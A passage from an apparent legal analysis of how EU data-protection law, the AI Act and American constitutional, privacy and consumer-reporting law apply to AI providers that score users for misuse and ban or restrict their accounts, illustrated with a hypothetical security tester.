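The CJEU disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU therefore held that the score played "a determining role" and that producing it counted as a decision. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the first time the CJEU had interpreted Article 22.

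The judges were worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as an automated decision. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain its scoring, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

That worry applies only partly to AI providers, which usually calculate the score and act on it themselves. A provider could argue that the score is only preparation and the ban is the decision. This argument is reasonable if a person really decides on the ban, but it doesn't help when a score automatically changes how the user is treated. If OpenAI's systems rate an account as potentially high risk and GPT-6 Astra then answers fewer of that account's questions about security, software has made the decision, whether the decision is taken to be the rating or the restriction.

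The ruling fits more closely when a business stands between the provider and the user. Suppose OpenAI tells the company behind a homework helper that a student using it is dangerous, and the company blocks nearly everyone OpenAI names. The company can't explain the rating to the student, and OpenAI can say that it blocked nobody. The court wanted to close this gap, so OpenAI's rating would probably count as a decision.

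### Human review and the Uber and Ola rulings

A provider can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but the person has to do more than approve what the software suggests. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with this in three judgments on 4 April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

The Uber judgment is the closest to a ruling on an AI account ban. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud without personal contact, and the drivers lost a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary. Uber said its staff had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the deactivations as automated decisions. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* commentary describes the ruling as a guide to what genuine human involvement should include.

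One issue in the Ola case was the "fraud probability score" that the company calculated for each driver. The court held that this score was also an automated decision, eight months before the CJEU reached a similar conclusion about credit scores. In the third case, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated their average ratings.

The drivers were asking for information, so winning didn't in itself restore anyone's account. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant explanations. In October 2023, after Uber had failed to comply with the orders, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance.

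The reasoning about human review should apply to AI providers almost unchanged. A reviewer is making a decision if they read the conversation, consider the user's explanation and can reject the flag, but probably not if they approve a ban every 30 seconds after glancing at the score.

It is hard to tell from approval rates alone whether reviewers are using their own judgment. If they ban 95 of every 100 accounts the monitor sends them, they may be following the score blindly, or the monitor may be very accurate. A provider could find out by adding accounts it knows are innocent to the queue. If reviewers ban 18 of 20 such accounts, they are following the score, but if they ban only one, they are judging the accounts themselves.

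### Which losses are serious enough

The drivers' loss of income made the effect on them obvious, but many people who lose access to a chatbot lose much less.

A ban may still have a legal effect because it ends a contract. In their 2017 guidelines on automated decisions, the EU's data protection authorities give cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. On that reading, someone whose paid subscription is cancelled by a monitor doesn't need to show further harm. Free accounts also come with terms of service, though a court might take losing a free account less seriously.

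If the decision doesn't end a contract, the user has to show that its effect is similarly serious. Money is only one measure of this. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (2025, published on BAILII), a phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment, and the Austrian authorities treated this as an automated decision. Many AI subscriptions cost more than that. But someone banned from Claude can usually open an account with another company the same day. That alternative would disappear if providers shared lists of banned users, or if only one company's model could do what the user needed.

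The table applies these tests to the responses providers use. Its answers are predictions, because courts haven't considered these facts.

| Response | Does software decide alone? | Is the effect serious enough? |
|---|---|---|
| One blocked answer | Usually | Rarely |
| A weaker model for one session | Usually | Rarely |
| Stricter refusals for months | Yes, if nobody reviews the rating | Possibly, for someone who needs the model for work |
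| Automatic closure of a paid account | Yes | Probably, because it ends a contract |
| A ban by a reviewer who reads the conversation | No | Yes, but Article 22 doesn't apply |

Months of stricter refusals are the hardest case for the tester. Each refusal looks trivial, but together they could make a self-employed person lose several clients. Where Article 22 applies, the GDPR requires the company to tell people about the automated decision-making and its likely consequences when it collects their data. A general statement that the company monitors for abuse probably wouldn't meet this requirement for a hidden tier with serious effects.

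### Exceptions for contracts, security and consent

Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

To rely on the contract exception, a provider would argue that it can't offer a safe service to millions of people if staff have to approve every ban. This argument has some force, since Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 950,000 hours, or about 1,000 people working full time for those six months. But many of those accounts were probably fake or broke regional rules, and a provider could close obvious fakes automatically while having people review established customers. The argument is therefore weak for a tester who has paid for two years, though it is good for a thousand accounts opened by one script.

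The exception for legally authorised decisions requires a law that authorises the decision and contains safeguards for the people affected. Under recital 71, such a law may allow automated decisions to monitor fraud and tax evasion, and "to ensure the security and reliability of a service". Providers may find this exception more attractive because the recital seems to describe their situation, but the recital does not itself authorise any decision, so they still have to find a law that does.

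The EU's AI Act doesn't authorise AI companies to ban users automatically. It requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include large cyberattacks, but this duty comes with no safeguards for a user who is wrongly banned. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had serious doubts about whether a national law written specifically for credit scoring was a sufficient legal basis, and the CJEU left that court to check. A general duty to keep a model safe looks like a weaker basis for automatic bans than that law was for credit scoring.

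Consent does little to help providers justify automated decisions about misuse. It must be explicit and freely given, so accepting long terms of service is unlikely to count, and a criminal could refuse.

When a provider relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let users obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An appeal that only reruns the monitor would not meet these requirements. Users with a hidden risk rating apparently have no appeal, which would not meet them either.

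The rules are stricter for sensitive information such as health data and political opinions. OpenAI's safety notes about suicide and self-harm will often be health data. Using a note to make a single answer gentler is unlikely to affect anyone seriously enough for Article 22 to apply. If software used the notes to close accounts, OpenAI would need the user's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

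### Records of suspected crimes

A provider that writes "attempted to build ransomware" in an account file is accusing somebody of something close to a crime. Article 10 of the GDPR allows companies to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or when a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, so legitimate interests alone aren't enough.

It's unclear whether Article 10 covers a private company's own suspicions. In *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), the CJEU applied the stricter rules to information about criminal proceedings even when nobody had established that the person committed the offence. In a Latvian case in 2021, it applied Article 10 to drivers' penalty points, because whether an offence counts as criminal depends on its nature and the severity of the penalty as well as its classification in national law. But in both cases a public authority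 had taken action against the person, whereas a misuse flag involves no public authority.

National laws differ on this. British law expressly includes alleged offences. Dutch courts have asked for something stronger than a reasonable suspicion of guilt.

An automated flag would rarely meet the Dutch standard because monitors are often wrong, but a reviewer's finding that a user had encrypted a named hospital's files and demanded money probably would. Oddly, this means that the more carefully a provider confirms a crime, the more likely it is to need special legal authority to record it. Deleting the finding would be worse for everyone, including any victims. National lawmakers could authorise AI providers to keep records of confirmed cases for a limited time, as they do for some fraud registers.

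In the meantime, providers can reduce the problem by recording what the user did. "Asked for code that encrypts files on other people's computers" is more accurate than "cybercriminal" and easier for the user to answer. Rewording a record won't take it outside Article 10 if the provider uses it as evidence of a crime.

### What the provider has to explain

When Article 22 applies, users can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. The Dun & Bradstreet case was about how much information that covers.

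CK, the customer the phone company had turned down, asked the rating company Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. This information suggested that her credit was very good, but the actual assessment had found that she couldn't afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she needed much more, including her own data, the mathematical formula and the value assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

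The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, in a form the person can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this requirement, but it may be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result. The law firm CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) summarizes the ruling as requiring companies to explain the algorithm rather than disclose it.

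An adequate answer to the tester might be: "We placed your account in a higher-risk tier because of 14 scans between 3 and 9 January. We found no evidence that the servers' owners had agreed to them. With that evidence, your account would have stayed in the normal tier." An answer that listed only "your prompts, account information and usage patterns" would be as unhelpful as the one CK received.

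A provider may reply that such details are trade secrets. According to the Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU's solution is to let a court or data protection authority examine the disputed information in private and weigh the company's interests against the user's. National law can't settle the question in advance, so Austria could not keep its rule, described by datenschutz notizen, that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret.

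The ruling doesn't settle how much weight to give a provider's concern that an explanation would help criminals evade the monitor. Confidential review would address that concern as well as it protects trade secrets.

This right to an explanation depends on Article 22, so a provider whose staff genuinely make the decision doesn't have to give one. Users still have a general right to a copy of their personal data, which should normally include any score and the flags behind it. A tester who suspects a hidden rating can therefore ask for it without first proving that software made a decision. SCHUFA told OQ her score in response to such a request.

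### Changes to Article 22 in the EU

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would have listed when companies may make certain automated decisions, replacing people's right not to face them. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this moved away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

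National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, moved back towards the existing law. The Council's explanatory note from April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its exceptions but makes the contract exception easier to use. In a draft from May, the Council of the EU (2026) explained that a company may let software decide even if a person could have made the decision. Where several automated methods work equally well, the company should choose the least intrusive one.

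The May draft would weaken one of the tester's best arguments. Under the present text, the tester can argue that an automated ban wasn't necessary because Anthropic could have hired reviewers. Under the draft, that option alone wouldn't rule out the exception. The provider would still have to show that the decision itself was necessary for the contract, and the tester would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

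A separate change could make the scoring itself easier to justify. In April the Council's presidency suggested dropping a proposed article on the use of personal data for AI, saying it added no legal certainty. A version of it returned in October. The privacy group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that this version would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest when they process data "in the context of AI", and calls it a "digital expropriation". White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes the same part of the package more mildly, as clarifying the legal grounds for using personal data in AI training. If noyb is right about how broad the wording is, a provider could try to use it to justify misuse monitoring as well as training. The change wouldn't remove the limits on automated decisions in Article 22.

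The Digital Omnibus is not law yet. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that talks can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, and that its members had proposed more than 1,000 amendments.

### The British reform

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, generally allows companies to make significant decisions by software alone. The main exception is for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information, where the old restrictions largely remain.

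In return, companies must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which is close to the test in the Uber case.

A British tester banned by software therefore can't argue that the ban was forbidden from the start, as a German tester might. But hidden risk tiers could be harder to defend, because the provider has to tell someone about a stricter tier if it affects their work seriously enough to count as a significant decision.

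The Act also creates a list of recognised legitimate interests, including preventing and detecting crime, which companies can rely on without weighing them against the person's interests. A provider might want to rely on one of these for its misuse scores, but the Act doesn't allow this when software alone makes a significant decision. In that case, the provider would have to use another legal ground or have a person decide.

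### Social scoring under the AI Act

Some critics want bans instead of procedural rights. In June 2026, Amnesty International called for a ban on AI risk-profiling systems, arguing that they discriminate and can produce misleading results (Computer Weekly, *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*, 2026). The EU's AI Act already bans two kinds of scoring, and both bans can apply to private companies.

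The better-known ban covers *social scoring*. It applies when an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the resulting score leads to bad treatment. That treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

An account-level misuse score meets the ban's opening conditions fairly easily. It builds up over time, asking a chatbot for things is arguably social behaviour, and a high score leads to worse treatment. The score normally falls outside the ban because the data and the penalty come from related contexts, as when a provider uses someone's requests to its model to decide how that model should answer that person.

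The European Commission's guidelines on the Act's bans, published in February 2025, support this reading. Under the guidelines, companies may score customers for fraud if they use relevant information, such as transaction history, and the consequences are justified and proportionate. The guidelines classify a welfare agency's estimate of benefit fraud risk as social scoring if it is based on a spouse's nationality or a person's behaviour on social media.

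A misuse score would move closer to the ban if the provider drew on unrelated behaviour, for example by reducing the tester's access to security functions because the tester had discussed a divorce, supported a fringe party or asked about debt. Those conversations took place on the same service but have nothing to do with hacking. Selling the score to insurers or landlords would be a much clearer violation. A company that also runs an email service should be careful too, since closing somebody's mailbox over a chatbot flag could cut them off from their bank and doctor. That might be proportionate for a user who planned a violent attack, but it wouldn't be for one who asked a few borderline questions about malware.

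Disproportionate treatment can also be a violation, and it requires no unrelated data. A permanent ban for one mistaken flag could qualify even if the provider looked only at security requests. A single error probably wouldn't turn ordinary monitoring into social scoring, but a policy of permanently banning users after one flag might.

### Predicting crime from a profile

The AI Act also bans systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. The ban doesn't apply to systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime on the basis of objective, verifiable facts.

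The Commission aims this ban mainly at the police and those who work for them. According to its guidelines, a private company that profiles customers in its ordinary business usually falls outside the ban if it assesses the risk of crime only incidentally. This reading fits a shop that looks for suspicious refunds better than an AI provider, whose cyber monitor exists to find people who may be committing crimes.

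The provider's better defence is that it judges people by what they did. Logs showing that a user asked for ransomware, tested it and uploaded a victim's files are objective facts linked to a crime. The defence is weaker for a score based only on a user's resemblance to earlier attackers. If the provider inferred that resemblance from nationality, working hours and an angry writing style, and passed the users' names to the police, it would be doing roughly what the law is meant to prevent.

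A referral for planned violence can rest on a user's specific statements or on a profile. A reviewer who reports a user for describing a target and a weapon relies on statements. A model that flagged lonely young men with an interest in guns would rely on a profile, even if some later turned out to be dangerous. The looser a provider's criteria for reporting people, the more carefully it should check that each report rests on something the person wrote or did.

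The ban therefore matters less to the tester than the GDPR does. A provider that mistakes an authorised server scan for misuse has misjudged whether the tester's conduct was permitted, rather than made a prediction from the tester's personality.

### Number, share, gravity and intent

The EU already has a rule on when repeated violations justify a suspension. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, requires online platforms to suspend people who frequently post *manifestly illegal* content. The platform must warn them beforehand and limit the suspension to a reasonable period. It has to judge each case individually and consider at least:

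- how many violations there were in a given period
- what share of the person's activity they made up
- how serious they were, including their consequences
- what the person intended, where the platform can tell

Considering what share of a user's activity is abusive guards against penalizing people for using the platform heavily, as a plain strike count does. The platform's terms of service must also explain the policy, give examples of what the platform takes into account, and state how long suspensions last. OpenAI doesn't publish its thresholds, so it would not meet this requirement.

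Article 23 probably doesn't cover an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. It applies to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information for users and distribute it to the public, but a chat normally stays between the user and the provider. Asking for an exploit also isn't posting illegal content. The rule could apply to public features, such as a gallery where users share images or custom chatbots. Web search might make a chatbot an online search engine under the Act, but Article 23 doesn't apply to search engines.

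The Act also generally requires any *hosting service*, meaning one that stores information for its users, to give reasons when it suspends an account over illegal content or content that breaks its terms. A chatbot that saves conversations may well qualify, though lawmakers had websites and cloud storage in mind when they wrote the category. If it does, a notice that gives only "cyber misuse" as the reason is probably too vague, because the Act requires the company to state the facts behind its decision and whether it used automated tools.

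AI providers could adopt the four factors voluntarily, but they would need to adapt them for people like the tester. If a monitor flags 10% of the tester's 2,000 requests, the tester has 200 flags, a high share of flagged requests, and requests for dangerous code. Only intent counts in the tester's favour, and it is the only factor the Act lets a platform leave out when the platform can't determine it. The word "manifestly" offers better protection, because a scan that might have been authorised isn't manifestly illegal. Under a rule modelled on Article 23, the scan wouldn't count as a violation until the provider had some evidence that the server's owner hadn't agreed to it.

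## American law on judging people by their records

A security tester in the United States has no general equivalent of the Article 22 right against automated decisions. American courts do object to profiling on an older principle, that the government should punish people for what they do, not for what they are. They developed this principle mainly in criminal cases, so it limits the police much more than it limits OpenAI or Anthropic.

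### Acts and status

California once made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics". A Los Angeles jury convicted a man named Robinson under this law after two police officers described needle marks on his arms. The judge had told the jurors they could convict him for being an addict even if they didn't believe he had used drugs in the city. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Robinson v. California* (1962). The justices treated addiction as an illness and reasoned that even one day in prison would be cruel and unusual punishment for having a cold. California could still punish people for buying, selling or using drugs.

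Most courts read *Robinson* as distinguishing status from conduct, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Eighth Amendment and Homelessness* (2024). The limit *Robinson* places on criminal law is narrow. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a city's penalties for camping on public property, and the majority noted that the Court had never relied on *Robinson* to block a criminal law in the 62 years since deciding it. The majority also described a more basic tradition that a crime normally requires both a will and an act.

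A misuse score fits this principle better than California's law did, because it starts with what the user asked for. But a tester in a higher-risk tier with no expiry date stays under suspicion between requests and has no clear way to end it, much as California could prosecute an addict "at any time before he reforms".

### Why juries rarely hear about a defendant's past

Prosecutors also generally can't use a defendant's earlier crimes or bad reputation to suggest that he probably committed the crime charged, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Michelson v. United States* (1948). The Court accepted that such evidence can be relevant, but was concerned that jurors give it too much weight and deny the defendant a fair chance to answer the charge.

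*Rule 404. Character Evidence; Crimes or Other Acts* (2015), part of the Federal Rules of Evidence, bars the use of a past act to prove that someone has a bad character and acted on it again. The act may be admissible to prove something more specific, such as a motive, a plan, knowledge or the absence of a mistake. This distinction is hard to apply, and federal courts disagree about how strictly to enforce it. *Character Assassination*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, proposes amending the rule to restore the ban on "trial by character".

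The rule sorts a provider's uses of a user's history fairly well. A court might admit a user's message about revenge on a server's owner because it suggests a motive for a later question about getting past the server's login. But the rule forbids inferring from the tester's 14 old flags that the tester is probably misusing the model again.

The Court's worry about jurors applies fully to the people who review flagged accounts, but less to software, which can give an old flag a fixed and fairly small weight. A reviewer who sees the label "higher risk" before reading the tester's conversation may read an ordinary scan as an attack. Providers could reduce this problem with little effort by withholding the score until reviewers have read the conversation and recorded an opinion.

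Defendants may present evidence of their own good character, but the prosecutor may then challenge it. When Michelson, on trial for bribing a tax agent, called five witnesses to vouch for him, the prosecutor could then ask four of them whether they had heard about his arrest 27 years earlier for receiving stolen goods. Trusted access works similarly, because a tester who asks for credit for legitimate work has to let the provider examine it.

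### Individual suspicion and profiles

In 1976, Illinois police got a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender, who they believed was selling heroin. They also patted down the 9 to 13 customers and found six packets of heroin on one of them, Ventura Ybarra. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that search unconstitutional, even though it had uncovered a crime. The police knew nothing about Ybarra except that he was in the tavern, and "mere propinquity" to a suspect didn't give them probable cause to search him. Someone whose account shares a network address with a criminal's is in much the same position as Ybarra.

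But police may base suspicion of an individual on facts that are each innocent on their own. Andrew Sokolow paid $2,100 for two plane tickets from a roll of $20 bills, and the name he gave the airline didn't match the listing for his phone number. He flew from Honolulu to Miami, stayed 48 hours, seemed nervous and checked no luggage. Federal agents stopped him on his return and found 1,063 grams of cocaine in his bags.

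In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the stop of a suspected drug courier, which an appeals court had ruled illegal. The appeals court had required at least one sign of ongoing crime, plus data showing that the other facts about him didn't also describe many innocent travellers. The Supreme Court majority rejected this test. It held that the facts together justified a brief stop, and that they kept their value as evidence even though they also appeared in the government's profile of drug couriers.

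The majority's reasoning resembles a calculation with likelihood ratios. If each of six facts is three times as common among couriers as among other travellers, and the facts are independent, together they multiply the odds that a traveller is a courier by 729. But people who go away for two days often take only hand luggage, so the short trip and the hand luggage are partly the same evidence. If they count as one fact, the multiplier falls to 243.

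In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that agents could adapt the profile to fit almost anyone. In earlier cases, agents had found passengers suspicious for leaving the plane first, last or in the middle, and for acting nervously or too calmly. A passenger's place in the queue can't help agents identify suspects if they treat every place as suspicious. A provider would make the same mistake if it counted clumsy prompts as signs of an amateur criminal and polished ones as signs of a professional.

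The data the appeals court wanted would be hard for airport police to collect. An AI provider could collect such data much more easily, by counting how many established, apparently innocent accounts show the same combination of signals. American law doesn't require that check, but a provider has little excuse for skipping it.

### Schauer's defence of generalisation

In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, Schauer (2006) argues that some profiling is good and some is bad, and that telling them apart can make the law more just. One of his examples is the pit bull, which many American towns banned in the 1980s after a series of attacks. Owners complained that the bans punished gentle dogs for what a few vicious ones had done. Schauer's answer is that the statistics make it reasonable to single out breeds that are more likely to attack (Harvard Gazette, 2003).

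According to a review, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* defends sound generalisations partly because they are often as accurate as individual assessments and cost less. The book also questions whether individual assessments avoid generalising. If a dog attacks a doll in a test, the tester still has to assume that dogs that attack dolls are more likely to attack children.

An account score built from the user's own requests still depends on a generalisation, because the provider assumes that the user will behave like other people with similar flags. This is true even though the score looks like the individual treatment that the dog owners wanted. The assumption is fairly safe for someone who has reworded a refused request 200 times, but much weaker for the tester, whose ordinary work triggers the monitor.

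So Schauer's argument answers the complaint that providers shouldn't generalise at all, but it doesn't justify every score. Part of his case is that assessing people individually can be expensive. When a provider can ask the tester to place a code on the client's server, this much better test takes only a few minutes and leaves little reason to rely on the cruder generalisation.

He didn't defend every accurate generalisation either. He opposed using ethnicity to select airline passengers for extra checks, partly because staff would probably give it too much weight, although he accepted that it could make screening more effective. Reviewers could also give a risk tier too much weight.

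### Harcourt's case against prediction

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt reached nearly the opposite conclusion in his 2007 book *Against Prediction*, where he argues that the criminal justice system should stop using statistical prediction. *Against Judgment* (Barnes, 2008) sets out Harcourt's three main criticisms and responds to them.

The first concerns how people react to being watched. Suppose that 100 misusers have accounts with many security flags and 1,000 have ordinary accounts. A provider moves most of its reviewers to the flagged accounts because they find more misuse per hour there. If this deters 10 misusers with flagged accounts, but weaker monitoring attracts 30 more to ordinary accounts, the total rises from 1,100 to 1,120. Reviewers can therefore find more misuse per hour even as the number of misusers grows. Harcourt made this argument about racial profiling by police,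 and stressed that nobody knew how strongly different groups would react. AI providers don't seem to know this about their users either.

His second criticism is the *ratchet effect*. If police search one group more often, they catch more of its offenders and may then treat those arrests as a reason to search the group even more. Suppose testers and other programmers are equally common and equally likely to misuse a model, but testers get 60% of a provider's reviews. About 60% of the misuse that reviewers find will be among testers, which seems to justify the provider's focus on them. The imbalance grows only if the provider then moves still more reviews to testers, but nothing in the data will correct it.

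An economist's reply, *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), argues that profiling is always efficient if the police do it properly, and that the ratchet effect depends on assuming that searches deter nobody and that the police make an obvious error. Barnes thinks that police could largely avoid the problem by allowing for the bias in their data or, better, by using an unbiased sample. A provider could get an unbiased sample by reviewing some accounts at random. Without one, the error is less obvious, because providers rarely hear about the misuse they miss.

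Harcourt's third criticism is that prediction changes people's idea of justice, because officials start to value whatever they can measure. He complained that criminal sentences now depend mainly on what a person's record suggests about future crimes. Barnes considers this Harcourt's most powerful argument but blames poor judgement rather than prediction itself. The criticism applies well to account scores, because a provider can easily count the tester's flags and just as easily leave out the contract that makes the work legitimate, which isn't in the logs.

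Harcourt mainly criticised predictions based on "statistical correlations between group traits and group criminal-offending rates". His objection is weaker against a score that uses only a person's own requests, but grows stronger with each trait the provider adds, such as location, occupation or resemblance to known attackers.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

None of these constitutional limits stops a private company from closing an account. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the First, which protects speech, apply to the government. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that YouTube doesn't become part of the government by hosting a huge amount of public speech. A court would probably say the same about a company that runs a chatbot.

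The legal position can change when a company works with the police. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents didn't need a warrant to look at what the employees had already found. If OpenAI's staff read a conversation on their own initiative and report it, the police can probably read it without a warrant too.

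The law is less clear when only software has examined the material. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's systems had flagged four email attachments because they matched known images of child sexual abuse. No Google employee had opened them, but a police officer did without a warrant, and the appeals court ruled the officer's search illegal. Another appeals court had allowed a similar search in *United States v. Miller* (2020), reasoning that the match made it virtually certain what the officer would find.

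A misuse monitor can't offer that certainty, because it judges new text and is often wrong. The software in those cases recognised copies of files that somebody had viewed before. Even under the more permissive ruling, police would have a weak argument for reading a conversation that only a classifier had flagged.

A company can also become an agent of the government. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests by private railways, including some that federal rules allowed but didn't require. The government had removed legal obstacles to the tests and made clear that it wanted them and their results. By contrast, courts have generally treated email companies' searches for child abuse images as private. Federal law requires those companies to report the images they find but doesn't require them to search.

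An AI provider that monitors for its own reasons is therefore in a fairly safe legal position. Its position would be much weaker if the FBI gave it a list of users to watch. A law requiring providers to scan every conversation for threats would also raise a constitutional problem that voluntary scanning doesn't.

### Emergency disclosure

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when email and storage companies can give customers' messages to others. Under one exception, a company may, but doesn't have to, give messages to a government body if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

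For this purpose, the Act counts only American bodies as government bodies. If the Act covered ChatGPT, OpenAI couldn't have used this exception to send the Tumbler Ridge conversations directly to Canadian police. It could still have sent them through an American agency or told the Canadian police who the user was.

Most cyber misuse wouldn't qualify as an emergency, because even a serious request, such as one for code to steal passwords, rarely puts anyone in physical danger. Another exception covers evidence of a crime that a company finds inadvertently, so it doesn't fit evidence found by a monitor built to look for crime. The provider could still disclose messages to protect its own rights or property, or wait for a warrant.

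Whether the Act covers chatbots is uncertain. Congress wrote it for companies that carry or store messages for other people, but a chatbot's provider is arguably the recipient of the user's messages, and a recipient can normally pass them on. The provider may also argue that users agreed to disclosure by accepting its terms of service. A careful company would probably still follow the emergency rule, because it is a reasonable standard even where it doesn't apply.

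### When a misuse score becomes a consumer report

Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a *consumer report* can be any communication by a consumer reporting agency about a person's character, reputation or way of life, if the recipient will use it to decide whether the person qualifies for credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions. A consumer reporting agency is an organisation that regularly collects or evaluates such information for others, for a fee or as a non-profit cooperative.

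A score that Anthropic calculates and uses itself isn't a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, because Anthropic doesn't give it to anyone else. The Act also excludes reports that describe only the sender's own dealings with the person. Anthropic could therefore tell OpenAI "we banned this user after 14 requests for ransomware" without making a consumer report.

The exclusion has limits that matter for misuse scores:

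- It covers only first-hand information. If OpenAI regularly passed Anthropic's warning on to other companies, it could become a consumer reporting agency.
- It requires the information to come *solely* from the sender's own dealings. Anthropic's ARiES score draws on public intelligence about known attackers, so a shared score of that kind might not qualify.
- It wouldn't protect a shared database that collected bans from several providers and helped them decide whether to accept new customers.

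Banks already have a database like that, called ChexSystems. It collects reports of mishandled accounts, and banks consult it before opening new ones. It operates as a consumer reporting agency, so people can get a copy of their file and dispute mistakes.

If AI providers set up an equivalent agency, the tester would gain rights that neither company offers now. A provider that rejected the tester because of a report would have to tell the tester so and name the agency. The agency would normally have to investigate a dispute within 30 days, follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy, and leave out most negative information more than seven years old. These rights are clearest for someone seeking a personal subscription, because the Act protects individual consumers and might not cover a consultancy's account.

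Shared bans would also make mistakes harder to escape, so providers would do better to share descriptions of attacks and stolen payment cards. This would offer much of the security benefit without rating people.

### The Rite Aid case

The most relevant American enforcement action is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for people it suspected of past theft or other trouble. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

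According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it, had filled its database with low-quality images and hadn't tracked how often the matches were wrong. False alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas. Rite Aid didn't tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from revealing it.

In the December 2023 settlement, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms developed from them. If it used another biometric security system, it would have to test the system for errors and bias, tell people when it added them to a database or acted against them, and answer their complaints. It would also have to shut the system down if it couldn't control the risks. Rite Aid disputed the allegations, and the settlement binds no other company.

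The FTC relied partly on its general power to stop *unfair* practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. That test isn't specific to faces, so a hidden risk tier could meet the first two conditions if the tester loses clients because of it and doesn't know it exists.

The third condition is harder to meet, because blocking cyberattacks has large benefits and a refused prompt does less harm than a public search. The FTC would have a much better case against a provider that had never measured its error rate than against one that tested its monitor and corrected mistakes. It can also act against deception, such as when a company promises that a person reviews every ban but software makes the decisions.

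### State rules in California and Colorado

California's rules on automated decisions took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use automated systems for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. They must then give people notice, a way to opt out in many cases, and an explanation on request. The rules cover only decisions about finance, housing, education, work and healthcare. They don't cover a decision to close a Claude account, even for someone who needs the account to earn a living. But a company that used misuse scores to reject job applicants could be covered.

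California's general privacy law may help the tester more. It lets people request the personal information a business holds about them, including inferences used to profile their behaviour or characteristics. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that this covers inferences the business makes itself, although it needn't reveal trade secrets. A Californian tester can therefore ask for their risk tier and seek to correct it, but the provider may claim a security exception.

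Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, but the state repealed it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect. Its replacement, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

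The new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It also drops annual impact assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the tester couldn't sue under it.

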